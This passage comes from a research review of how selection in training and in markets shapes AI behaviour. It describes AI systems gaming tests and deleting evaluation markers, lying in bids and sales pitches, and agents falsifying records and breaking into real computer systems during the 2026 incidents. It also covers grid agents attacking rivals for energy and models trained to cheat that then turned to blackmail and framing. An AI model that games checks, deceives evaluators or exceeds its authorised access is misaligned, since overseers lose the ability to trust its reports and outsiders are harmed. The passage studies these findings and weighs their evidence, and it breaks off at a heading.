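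For example, suppose capability can contribute up to 2.0 and deception up to 0.5. Only an AI with the maximum of both reaches the highest total, 2.5, while an equally capable but honest AI gets 2.0, so the deceptive one multiplies 1.25 times as fast. Deception remains an advantage as capability improves, because the AI collects both rewards. If deception added only 0.02, deceptive AIs would still eventually dominate, but a deceptive variant would need 462 generations to grow from 1% of the population to a majority. The theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes, and people might well change the rules in the meantime.

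In this model, deception matters when people decide whose successors will get computing power. If they base that decision partly on conversations with the AI, or on its own account of its work, a misleading AI can gain from it. The AI doesn't have to intend anything, since Harris treats the choice of successor as a mechanical property of the program. Boudry would reject the premise that selection rewards deception, but his objection concerns a different moment, after an AI is deployed, when he thinks its spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. If he is right, *f*_D is zero and there is no advantage to select for.

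Punishment could make deception unprofitable on average, but selection favours the best reachable strategy. A successor might deceive only where evaluators rarely notice, like the purchasing agent that bribes only where it is unlikely to get caught. Evaluators therefore have to make every reachable deceptive strategy unprofitable, which is much harder. Lo and Zhao find that when evaluators make mistakes, heavy penalties can even favour AI that only appears to comply.

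The assumption that capability and deception are independent is also questionable. Misleading people convincingly might take effort away from real work, in which case no AI could have the maximum of both. Selection could still favor deception, however. An AI with 1.9 points from capability and 0.3 from deception would total 2.2 and beat an honest one with 2.0, leaving people with AI that was both less honest and less useful than it could have been.

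### Maximum fitness and catastrophe

Programs with high fitness may still be bad for people. Harris calls a program's value to humans its utility, and writes μ(*f*) for the average utility of programs with fitness *f*. If μ is continuous and bounded, average utility converges to μ(*f*\*) under the same two conditions as before. This value could be negative if the fittest programs are harmful.

Even this can fail if utility has no lower limit. Suppose each ordinary program does one unit of good, while one program in a million does a billion units of harm. The average is then 999 units of harm per program, although almost every program does good. In the model, unfit programs become ever rarer but may never disappear completely, so extreme enough harm can outweigh their rarity. In Harris's example, utility is the logarithm of fitness, which is minus infinity for a program with zero fitness,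 so one such program makes the average minus infinity. Real losses are presumably finite, but human extinction would be a large enough loss for the same arithmetic to matter.

Unlimited fitness also causes problems. A new program can then be so successful that it outweighs every copy made before it, while most of its own successors are failures. With η at 0.1, failures could repeatedly make up almost 90% of the population even as average fitness grew without limit. This is one reason Harris suggests bounding fitness, which in practice would mean capping the computing power that any one program's successors can receive.

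Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out a lot. The AI systems don't communicate, form coalitions or adapt to what humans do, and their lineages can't merge code, although AI developers routinely borrow each other's designs. It is hard to know whether these omissions make the model overstate or understate the problem of deception. An AI that could observe how evaluators award computing power could design successors to exploit them, which would make deception more of a problem than in the model. But evaluators who discovered a fraud could change how they award computing power, and the model's fixed fitness function doesn't allow for that.

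### A simulation of better and worse tests

The additive model assumes a reward for deception, whereas *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates the tests that create that reward. Each simulated AI model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers. Its alignment signal measures how well it does on an alignment test, and its true value measures how much good or harm it does in the world. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well on the test but does harm. This is a weaker sense of the word than usual, since the belief need not be an attempt to mislead anyone. For example, a medical AI's preference for a popular but useless treatment would count as deceptive.

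Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's fitness is the average alignment signal of the activated beliefs. Fitter models are more likely to become parents of the next generation. Eicher ran most settings 50 times and measured the population's fitness, its true value and its share of deceptive beliefs.

Much depends on ρ, the correlation between alignment signal and true value. When beliefs come from a standard bell-shaped distribution, the share that is deceptive at the start is

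1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This is 25% when the test is uncorrelated with true value, about 10% when the correlation is 0.8, and zero when the correlation is perfect.

In the simplest version, successors were exact copies of their parents. With no correlation, 35% of beliefs ended up deceptive and the average true value was about zero. With a perfect correlation, no beliefs were deceptive and the average true value was 0.40. The final test scores were nearly the same throughout, between 0.39 and 0.43, so no one could have told from the scores alone whether a population's true value was high or near zero.

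Selecting harder on the same test hardly changed the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19% and 21% across the selection strengths Eicher tried in this version. When beliefs could also change randomly between generations, strong selection raised scores to 0.96, compared with 0.70 without these mutations. But true value fell slightly as selection grew stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

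Another version drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. Even when the deceptive cluster supplied only 10% of the beliefs, 32% were deceptive at the end. Eicher finds this increase troubling, though selection may not explain all of it. Beliefs from the neutral cluster have an average value only just above zero, so some of them score well but do harm, and these also count as deceptive.

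Eicher then tried to improve the testing. In one scenario, evaluators gradually got better at recognising true value. This reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell and the gain in true value was too small to distinguish clearly from chance. In another, evaluators kept changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs, which by itself lowered true value. Only a combination of better evaluators, adaptive tests and mutation clearly raised true value (by 0.12) and cut the deceptive share (by 8.7 points) without lowering fitness.

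The paper's conclusion goes further and states that the combination improved all three measures. Its results don't support this, because the change in fitness was slightly negative and well within the range of chance. The results also don't show that all the ingredients were necessary, since Eicher didn't test them in pairs.

A fall in fitness isn't obviously bad here, although Eicher calls the sacrifice "economically destructive". Fitness in this simulation is just the test score, and stricter tests give lower scores. The loss would become real if customers or investors compared scores without considering how strict the tests were. A developer with strict tests could then lose business to one with easy tests, which is the kind of pressure Hendrycks worries about.

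The simulation helps separate the effect of a test's quality from the effect of how strongly models are selected on it, but its numbers aren't forecasts. The simulated beliefs have fixed values and act independently, all the evaluators are alike, and none of the models can plan. Experiments on trained language models are better evidence of how real systems respond to selection.

### Would objective tests remove the pressure?

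Harris proposes a different remedy, allocating computing power to AI systems by their performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgement. The systems might still exploit flaws in the tasks, which is known as reward hacking. But they would gain nothing by fooling human evaluators, because human opinions would not affect which systems spread.

This works best where a computer can check the answer. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how persuasive the AI is, and a computer can time whether a new program runs faster than the old one. Some broader human interests can also be measured, though usually more slowly, such as how many patients survive an operation or how much electricity a factory uses. Many others have no agreed measure and require judgement, such as whether a divorce settlement is fair or whether a patient understood the treatment she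 agreed to.

Selection on a measure can damage the interests that the measure leaves out. Imagine that an AI runs a care home on a fixed budget, and that its successors get computing power according to how few falls and infections the residents have. Chatting with residents takes carers' time away from preventing falls, so the successors that cut the chatting do better. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves more generally that if a measure rewards only some of the things people value, and the optimisation settles down, everything the measure omits ends up at its minimum. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, the agents' accuracy collapsed for much the same reason.

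The minimum needn't be zero, however. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* also shows that the loss becomes serious once the minimums are low enough, which suggests that setting higher minimums by law could limit the damage. For example, a rule could require an hour of company a day for each resident, though it would be hard to require that the company be kind.

Automatic tests don't rule out deception either. The self-modifying system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) already uses them to decide which agents reproduce. Lo and Zhao report that one descendant in this system got a perfect score on an evaluation of whether agents falsely claimed to have used tools, by deleting the markers that the evaluation used to detect such claims. In Harris's terms, this is reward hacking rather than deception of a human, but a person who relied on the same markers would also have been misled. AI that can defeat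 automatic monitors can therefore deceive people who use those monitors to supervise it.

A flawed evaluator does more harm when agents search more effectively. In Lo and Zhao's model of agents that direct their own evolution, an agent tries out variants of itself and keeps the one its evaluator rates highest. If the evaluator has the wrong target, the agent converges on that target, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. Selection on real results can eventually correct the population if some lineage already behaves correctly, but this can be very slow. Suppose the best behaviour is to take some action 60% of the time, and the evaluator rewards taking it 55% of the time. Once the others have settled on 55%, a correct lineage that starts as one in 10,000 would need about 1,800 generations to reach a majority. The self-directed agents in Lo and Zhao's simulations needed only about six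 generations to remove 99% of their initial shortfall. Selection is slow in this example because such a small error reduces growth by only about half a percent per generation. Larger errors reduce growth more, but selection corrects them faster.

This kind of correction also works only if the real results are ones people care about. A care home that neglects its residents' need for company may still be profitable, in which case market selection would never correct the neglect.

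The remedy is hardest to apply when human judgement and the objective tests disagree. Suppose an AI passes every test, but its developers notice that it treats elderly customers with contempt and refuse to fund its successors. Because their decision now affects which AI gets successors, selection again favours AI that hides whatever would make them refuse. Forbidding them to refuse would remove the pressure to deceive them, but they could then no longer stop a harm that no test measures. They could keep that power and still reduce the pressure by judging evidence the AI can't edit. For instance, talking to the customers would be safer than reading the AI's report about them.

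## What happens when AI systems are selected for success in practice?

Harris's theorem describes what selection will do if deception gives an advantage, but not whether it does when language models compete for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over customers, voters and readers, then checked how honest the models still were. They concluded that making models more competitive makes them less aligned, but their tables support a weaker conclusion.

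### Training models to please an audience

El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to be truthful. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who commented on the messages and chose between them.

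In one training method, El and Zou kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In the other, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Each trained model competed with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct. The table gives the percentage of contests each trained model won (50 means no improvement) and the percentage of its messages that GPT-4o flagged.

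| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, choices only | Qwen, choices and comments | Llama, untrained | Llama, choices only | Llama, choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: contests won | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
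| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: contests won | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: harmful encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

El and Zou count ten cases, one for each pairing of model and type of misconduct, and report that misconduct increased in nine. The exception is Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with one method and 5.53% with the other, even though the trained models won more contests.

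Some of the increases are very small. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% with the first method, but only from 0.91% to 1.43%. That is about five more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen also gained almost nothing in sales. The clearest increase is in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. Qwen's highest rate was still below Llama's lowest.

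The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of Llama. In the version that gained 6.3 points, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points with the increases in misconduct by a Qwen model that gained 2.4 points. Only the social media figures, a gain of 7.5 points and 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single model.

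Much of the misconduct was subtle. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story said at least 78. Populism is harder to classify. El and Zou count attacks on "the radical progressive left" in a candidate's statement as misalignment, but human politicians often win elections with such language.

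El and Zou also showed product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time, so the simulation predicted people's preferences well. But the participants didn't buy anything, so the test couldn't show whether buyers would return a watch case after finding out it wasn't silicone.

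Lying also can't explain most of this model's success. Its rate of misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 percentage points, so even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, lying would account for only 0.3 of the roughly six points the model gained. Qwen's social media posts are more worrying, because on the same assumption disinformation could account for up to 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained.

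The results depend partly on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income and so on), the models again won more contests, but misconduct rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons between a trained and an untrained model, compared with 18 of 20 for the original audience. Misrepresentation and populism rose in every comparison with both audiences, while disinformation in elections didn't change on average.

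A useful control would have been a model trained on randomly picked messages, because training a model on its own writing may change its honesty no matter who picks the messages. In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, for example, accuracy rose even when survival was random, though the rise may have been due to chance.

*Moloch's Bargain* tests selection in training, the lowest of the levels described at the start. The audience selected messages, and training changed the model that wrote them. No model was driven from the market or copied more than a rival. The study is good evidence that a company could unintentionally make its AI less honest by training it on customers' choices, but it doesn't show that dishonest models would drive out honest ones. Providers of training services can also restrict what a model is trained on. OpenAI's commercial service rejected the election data El and Zou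 tried to use, though they found no similar restriction on sales or social media.

### Agents that compete for contracts

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from competition by rewriting their own instructions. Two agents bid for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and timelines. A client, played by GPT-4o, chose between them based only on their public statements, and an auditor who could see the profiles counted the false claims.

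The six models tested were dishonest even before they adapted. In single-round contests, each made a false claim in at least 84% of sessions, although the instructions didn't mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive made them lie more but didn't help them win much more often. GPT-5's share of deceptive statements rose from 64% to 78%, while its win rate rose only from 6% to 8%.

The agents then reviewed a contest and revised their instructions once. When deception was allowed, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it lied more often. Ying and colleagues report that agents also became more deceptive when nobody steered them either way. Deceptive strategies worked across many kinds of contract, but honest ones often failed outside the setting where the agent had learned them.

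This is easy to believe, given that the client couldn't check anything. No one in the bidding contests had to deliver the work, so they are a fair model of a market in which buyers can't judge quality even afterwards, but not of most repeat business. When a builder promises a kitchen in two weeks and takes ten, the customer will usually complain and tell the neighbours.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but their experiment can't establish this. In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. To test this, they would have needed a population of deceivers, a few honest newcomers, and a rule by which winners leave more successors. Instead, they studied single agents that each revised their written instructions once. This is learning within an agent, which is closest to selection in training,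 except that training changes the agent's parameters.

Of these experiments, only the one by Pilgrim and colleagues tests selection among competing systems, because its profitable agents left successors. In the market that charged for each token, descendants of the most successful founder made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 47% in the market that rewarded accuracy.

Chance alone also eliminated many lineages. When the researchers removed agents at random, fewer than seven of the 20 founding lineages survived on average, and the largest made up 32% of the final population. The dominance of a few model families on Hugging Face is weak evidence that their traits gave them an advantage, because some families would have come to dominate anyway.

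Pilgrim and colleagues also found a link between writing more and answering correctly even among agents that faced no selection. The correlation was 0.78 in that group and 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. A company could check for such links before it sets any prices. If cheap answers already tend to be wrong, a market that rewards cheapness will probably produce more wrong answers.

### Agents that compete for food

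*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents lived on a grid, used up energy by moving, and died when they had none left. They could eat, share, attack and kill other agents, or use 150 units of energy to produce offspring. Their instructions described the world and the possible actions but didn't tell them to survive or reproduce. When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced anyway, and their numbers grew exponentially.

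The researchers then put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. One attacker's message to its victim was "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The two Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared.

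Calling the situation a game in the instructions greatly reduced some models' attack rates. GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. These rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model, so the differences are uncertain. GPT-4o would then have attacked five times out of six without the word "game" and once out of six with it, a difference that would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

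In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly strip of poison. GPT-4o always obeyed when there was a safe path, but only a third of the time when it had to cross the poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models "survival-oriented heuristics". That may be right for some models, but the instinct is fragile, since several of the strongest models lacked it and the word "game" could largely suppress it. The behavior looks more like a habit of playing a part in a familiar kind of story, though the victim loses its energy under either explanation. Boudry explains AI deception in roughly the same way, as playing a part.

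These agents had offspring, but the researchers didn't test whether offspring inherited differences that affected their survival. The study therefore shows how existing models behave under scarcity, but not which behaviors scarcity would select for. A natural next step would be to put aggressive and peaceful variants in one world and count each variant's descendants, as Tom Ray could do with the programs in Tierra.

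Behaviour can also pass from one agent to another without offspring. This is called horizontal inheritance, and it could work much faster than births and deaths. *You Only Align Once* (2026) uses a similar world with 100 agents, half of which need mostly sugar and half mostly spice, so they have to trade to stay alive. The agents rewrite their rules and their beliefs about whom to trust as they go, and the study tests whether a few cooperative "seed" agents can spread cooperation to the rest.

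### Does cheating on tests lead to worse behaviour?

Developers reward models for passing tests far more often than they make them compete for resources. A model can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the test. Several experiments suggest that it can learn something broader than that one trick, which could do more damage.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Honest solutions would fail these tests, and the instructions hinted at ways to cheat. The models that learned to cheat ended up doing so almost every time. The researchers then tested these models in quite different scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules,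 which would lead the firm to expand its use of AI.

Misalignment rose at about the point in training when models started to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, so the training on code itself is unlikely to have been the cause.

Jose and Stastny found a simple remedy, which researchers call inoculation prompting. They told some models during training that exploiting the tests counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models cheated just as much, but they scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. A plausible explanation is that training a model to do something it associates with wrongdoing also makes it more inclined to other wrongdoing, and that permission breaks the association. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models trained on examples of test-gaming or insecure code. These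 models kept the narrow habit but showed much less general misalignment.

The permission had to come at the right time, however. Jose and Stastny also trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents presenting test-gaming as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to defend this view, even under hostile questioning. But after training on the faulty tests, it became more misaligned than models that had read no such documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. So developers can't safely use a model's stated beliefs to predict how further training will change it.

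Inoculation also isn't fully reliable. Jose and Stastny mention another group that repeated this kind of experiment and found no measurable benefit from the prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that inoculation and two other common remedies can hide the problem instead of removing it. To test one of the other two, diluting the bad training examples with good ones, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answer like code.

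In inoculated models, any instruction that resembled the one used in training could trigger the misconduct, even if it meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the models learned from their own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on examples rather than on success at a task, so their work shows more about how misconduct can survive attempts to remove it than about how it arises.

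These experiments all concern selection in training, but they also matter for selection at higher levels. A company choosing which model to release would see the same clean results from a conditionally misaligned model as from a good one. If the misaligned model were also slightly better at its job, the company would probably release it.

### The break-ins of 2026

The experiments above took place in artificial worlds and mostly used older or smaller models. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are the best field evidence so far of what advanced agents do when it is hard to succeed honestly.

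OpenAI gave three outside researchers six days on its premises to study the attack on Hugging Face mentioned earlier. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest. Of these, 97 showed interest in the program that would score their work, and for about 60 it seemed to be the main motive. About 30 mainly wanted solutions to their tasks or records of earlier attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

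Many of the agents had an impossible task. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they thought the scorer would read their records and disqualify them, so hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this check. OpenAI hadn't set one up, and the agents could have cheated successfully within hours.

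The agents knew the attack was outside their instructions. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few limited their actions on ethical grounds, and one refused to take part. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

Some agents also made sacrifices for the others by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. One researcher told METR that OpenAI may have trained the agents to collaborate in some situations. That would be a simpler explanation than the nepotism Hendrycks predicted among copies of an AI. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, but kin selection explains helpfulness by the extra copies it leaves, and these agents left none because OpenAI had started every agent.

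The agents' techniques did spread, however. Agents copied each other's ways of organising messages and proving their identity, and later arrivals picked up some of these habits. A method for falsifying parts of their own records reached about 7% of the agents METR studied. The techniques varied, agents copied them, and some caught on more than others without any human choosing which survived. The techniques therefore roughly met Lewontin's conditions, even though the agents themselves didn't.

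METR had more than a thousand very long records to read and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, which seriously limits its account. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents involving its models. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that everything was simulated. After further study, it concluded that the models had misread the evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

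The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. Researchers replayed parts of the incident with increasingly strong hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that it might be doing real harm but continued until the evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

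Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. The OpenAI agents did coordinate and falsify records, though mainly to deceive the scorer and get past automatic security checks. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to hide from people. In both sets of incidents, the models harmed outsiders as a by-product of trying to finish a task. This counts as conflict in the sense used here because the models broke into other people's systems, but there is little sign of hostility.

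### Was selection responsible?

Selection in training is an obvious possible cause. If reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, whatever the method, the model might well become an agent that will do almost anything to score well. The experiments on faulty tests show that this can happen. Whether it happened at OpenAI is unknown, because METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

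Anthropic's findings don't fit a simple version of this explanation. Its researchers found biased reasoning in records from reinforcement learning. If training had been rewarding that reasoning directly, it should have become more common as training went on, but it didn't. They found no single root cause. But Kaplan wrote three months later that Anthropic had evidence of flawed training environments contributing to some recent incidents, so it's still reasonable to suspect that selection in training caused at least part of the behaviour.

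The trend across Anthropic's models is more encouraging. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks that changes to its training environments explain the improvement, and found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning. In the Price equation, this is a change in transmission, because the developer altered the successors, whether or not customers preferred the more careful models. A rate of 30% is still high. The newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so it is hard to say how they would behave in a real system.

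Selection among deployed systems can't explain the incidents. Most of the OpenAI agents ran on a research model that the company never intended to sell, so no customer had chosen it for its persistence and it hadn't displaced a more cautious competitor.

There is no evidence yet that inherited differences in behaviour of this kind are changing which deployed AI systems spread. The Hugging Face data don't show whether honesty, recklessness or deception helped some model families to spread. Pilgrim and colleagues found that inherited differences determined which agents survived, but in a market of 20 agents built for the study. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no existing system is a full society of AI agents, which would need large numbers of autonomous agents that keep interacting, with individual objectives and shared rules. The simulations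 built so far have only some of these features, so their results may not carry over to a society that has them all.

Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. A company could randomly offer customers one of two versions of the same model. Both would have the same price and speed, but one would exaggerate what it has achieved. The company could then record which version customers more often keep, recommend and pay to have adapted. Companies already run such comparisons to decide which models to release, so some may already have much of this evidence.

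## Does depending on humans favour AI that helps them?

A trial of two versions of a model would show what customers reward today. Lo and Zhao ask whether any kind of reward could keep AI helpful over many generations. They start from Butler's hope that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. They find that dependence isn't enough, because helpfulness spreads only if systems that help people do better than those that don't.

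Lo and Zhao call a system's behaviour aligned if it provides a service to humans but reduces the system's own replication. Their definition covers only behaviour, unlike Christiano's, which was about what a system is trying to do, so "helpful" is a clearer word here than "aligned".

### Why shared benefits are not enough

Suppose two AI lineages of equal size run on the same power grid, and neither would grow if nobody maintained it. One lineage uses a tenth of its resources for maintenance, which lets both lineages grow the resources they have left by 20% per generation. The helpful lineage therefore grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 per generation, and its rival by 1.2. The helpful lineage is better off than if it had done nothing, but its share of the AI population falls from half to 9% after 22 generations. A larger benefit would not change these shares, because both lineages receive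 it and only one uses resources to provide it.

An AI that keeps people healthy and productive enough to build more data centres also helps rival lineages, since they can all use data centres. Helpfulness can spread only if humans return the favour to the particular lineage that helped them. Hendrycks expected such reciprocity to last only while people had something to offer. Lo and Zhao work out how much people would have to offer and how precisely they would have to direct it to that lineage.

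### Help after a shared failure

In the simplest version of the model, people offer AI systems repairs. Copies of one AI model share the same parameters and often the same data centres, so a faulty update, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown could stop every copy in a lineage. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. If all the copies stopped, someone would have to restore them. If people first restore the systems that have been useful to them, helpfulness is a slight disadvantage in each normal generation but an advantage after a disaster.

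Suppose that disaster strikes once in 50 generations, that helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, and that only helpful copies are restored after the disaster. A lineage in which no copy helps grows fastest for 49 generations and then disappears. A lineage in which every copy helps survives, but it loses 10% of its growth in each of the 49 normal generations. If a fifth of the copies help, the lineage loses only 2% in each normal generation, and a fifth of its copies are restored. After the 50 generations it is about 13 times as large as the lineage in which every copy helps, and no other mixture does better.

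In general, let *p* be the probability of a shared failure in each generation and *c* the cost of helping, as a fraction of a copy's resources. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s*, the targeting accuracy, and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The difference between these probabilities is *r* = 2*s* − 1. Finally, *h* is how well the systems can restore themselves, as a fraction of how well humans can restore them. If *s* is above one half and people offer only restoration, selection favours a helpful share of

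*p* / *c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*) / *r* − (1 − *p*) × *h* / *r*

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it exceeds one. Lo and Zhao call the terms hedge, leakage and substitution. The hedge is the value of the insurance, which is greater when failures are common and helping is cheap. Leakage is the protection that unhelpful copies get for free when people restore them by mistake. Substitution is the protection that the systems provide for themselves.

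With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.1, as in the example, the helpful share comes out as follows.

| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair | Self-repair at 5% of human capacity | Self-repair at 10% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even if the systems can't repair themselves at all, people have to choose with more than about 85.5% accuracy before selection favours any helpfulness. If people chose at random, helpful copies would be at a disadvantage because they would get nothing extra for helping.

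Better engineering also weakens the incentive. If shared failures happened once in 200 generations instead of once in 50, the hedge would fall from 20% to 5%, and even slight leakage would eliminate it.

### Rewards in normal times

People can also reward helpful systems when nothing has gone wrong, for instance with money, data or hardware. Let *B* be the value of the reward as a fraction of what a copy normally produces. Selection favours full helpfulness if

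*r* × *B* ≥ *c*

This closely resembles Hamilton's rule, with targeting in place of relatedness. Hendrycks used the rule to argue that kinship gives AI almost no reason to make sacrifices for people. In Lo and Zhao's model, people can make up for the missing kinship by targeting rewards accurately. At 90% accuracy, a reward worth 12.5% of normal output is enough to make every copy helpful. At 60% accuracy, it would have to be worth 50%. A smaller reward of 5%, at 90% accuracy, still raises the share of helpful copies from 8% to 21%.

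This is probably the paper's most practical result, because customers and investors already pay for AI and don't have to wait for a disaster to act. It also qualifies Cowen's expectation that AI will evolve to please people, since in this model, rewarding harmful flattery is a targeting error.

### What undoes the arrangement

Selection may favour better self-repair, which would weaken AI's incentive to help humans. Suppose a lineage can spend its resources either on helping people or on its own backups. At 90% accuracy, each 1% of output spent on helping secures an extra 8% of the restoration humans could provide. Once spending that 1% on backups would secure more restoration, selection favours spending all of the resources on backups, and helpfulness drops abruptly to zero.

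Mutualisms, relationships that benefit both species, often break down when one partner stops needing the other. Mohseni cites *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria, the parts of a cell that usually supply its energy, after it acquired a chemical pathway that made them unnecessary. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most what it would lose without them. If people need 30% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, such an AI will give them that share only if it would lose more than 30% of its output without their cooperation. This condition depends directly on how much of the AI's capability relies on people, rather than on how capable it is overall.

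Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose targeting is perfect and the systems can restore themselves 5% as well as humans can, so that the helpful share is 15%. If the AI population doubles while people can do no more repair work, each system gets half as much help. Self-repair then restores 10% as much as human help does, and the helpful share falls to 10%. Another doubling brings it close to zero. Helpfulness eventually disappears for good if the AI population can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, disasters keep cutting the population back, and helpfulness may return.

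This dilution depends on the kind of repair. Technicians can replace only so many burnt-out chips in a day, but one software patch can fix a million copies as easily as ten. Elsewhere in the paper, Lo and Zhao assume repairs that work like software patches, which a growing AI population doesn't dilute.

People may also stop targeting, because finding out which systems are really helpful takes time and money, and those who don't contribute can still enjoy the results. Lo and Zhao model this with two types of people, those who pay to target and those who restore systems at random. If helpful AI benefits both types equally, targeting is a public good, and the people who pay for it fall behind until their type dies out.

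The outcome can be better if people who choose AI carefully get some of the benefit themselves, for example by ending up with better AI than their neighbours. But enough people have to do this. In the worked example, if careful people never made a mistake and everyone else chose at random, more than 71% of the population would have to be careful before selection favoured any helpfulness. Below that level, careful people get no benefit from their care, so their number shrinks further.

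Lo and Zhao's version of this argument is the least realistic part of the model, because targeting spreads or dies out through human births, with a generation of 25 to 30 years. People can take up or drop habits much faster than that. They can also make everyone pay for audits, as they do for food inspectors. The underlying problem remains, though, because few customers would pay extra to audit an AI mainly for the benefit of strangers.

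*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In a simplified version of its model, stronger reciprocity between humans and AI leaves both sides at least as well off. But this result assumes a given level of reciprocity, whereas Lo and Zhao ask whether reciprocity would survive.

### When some help is too little

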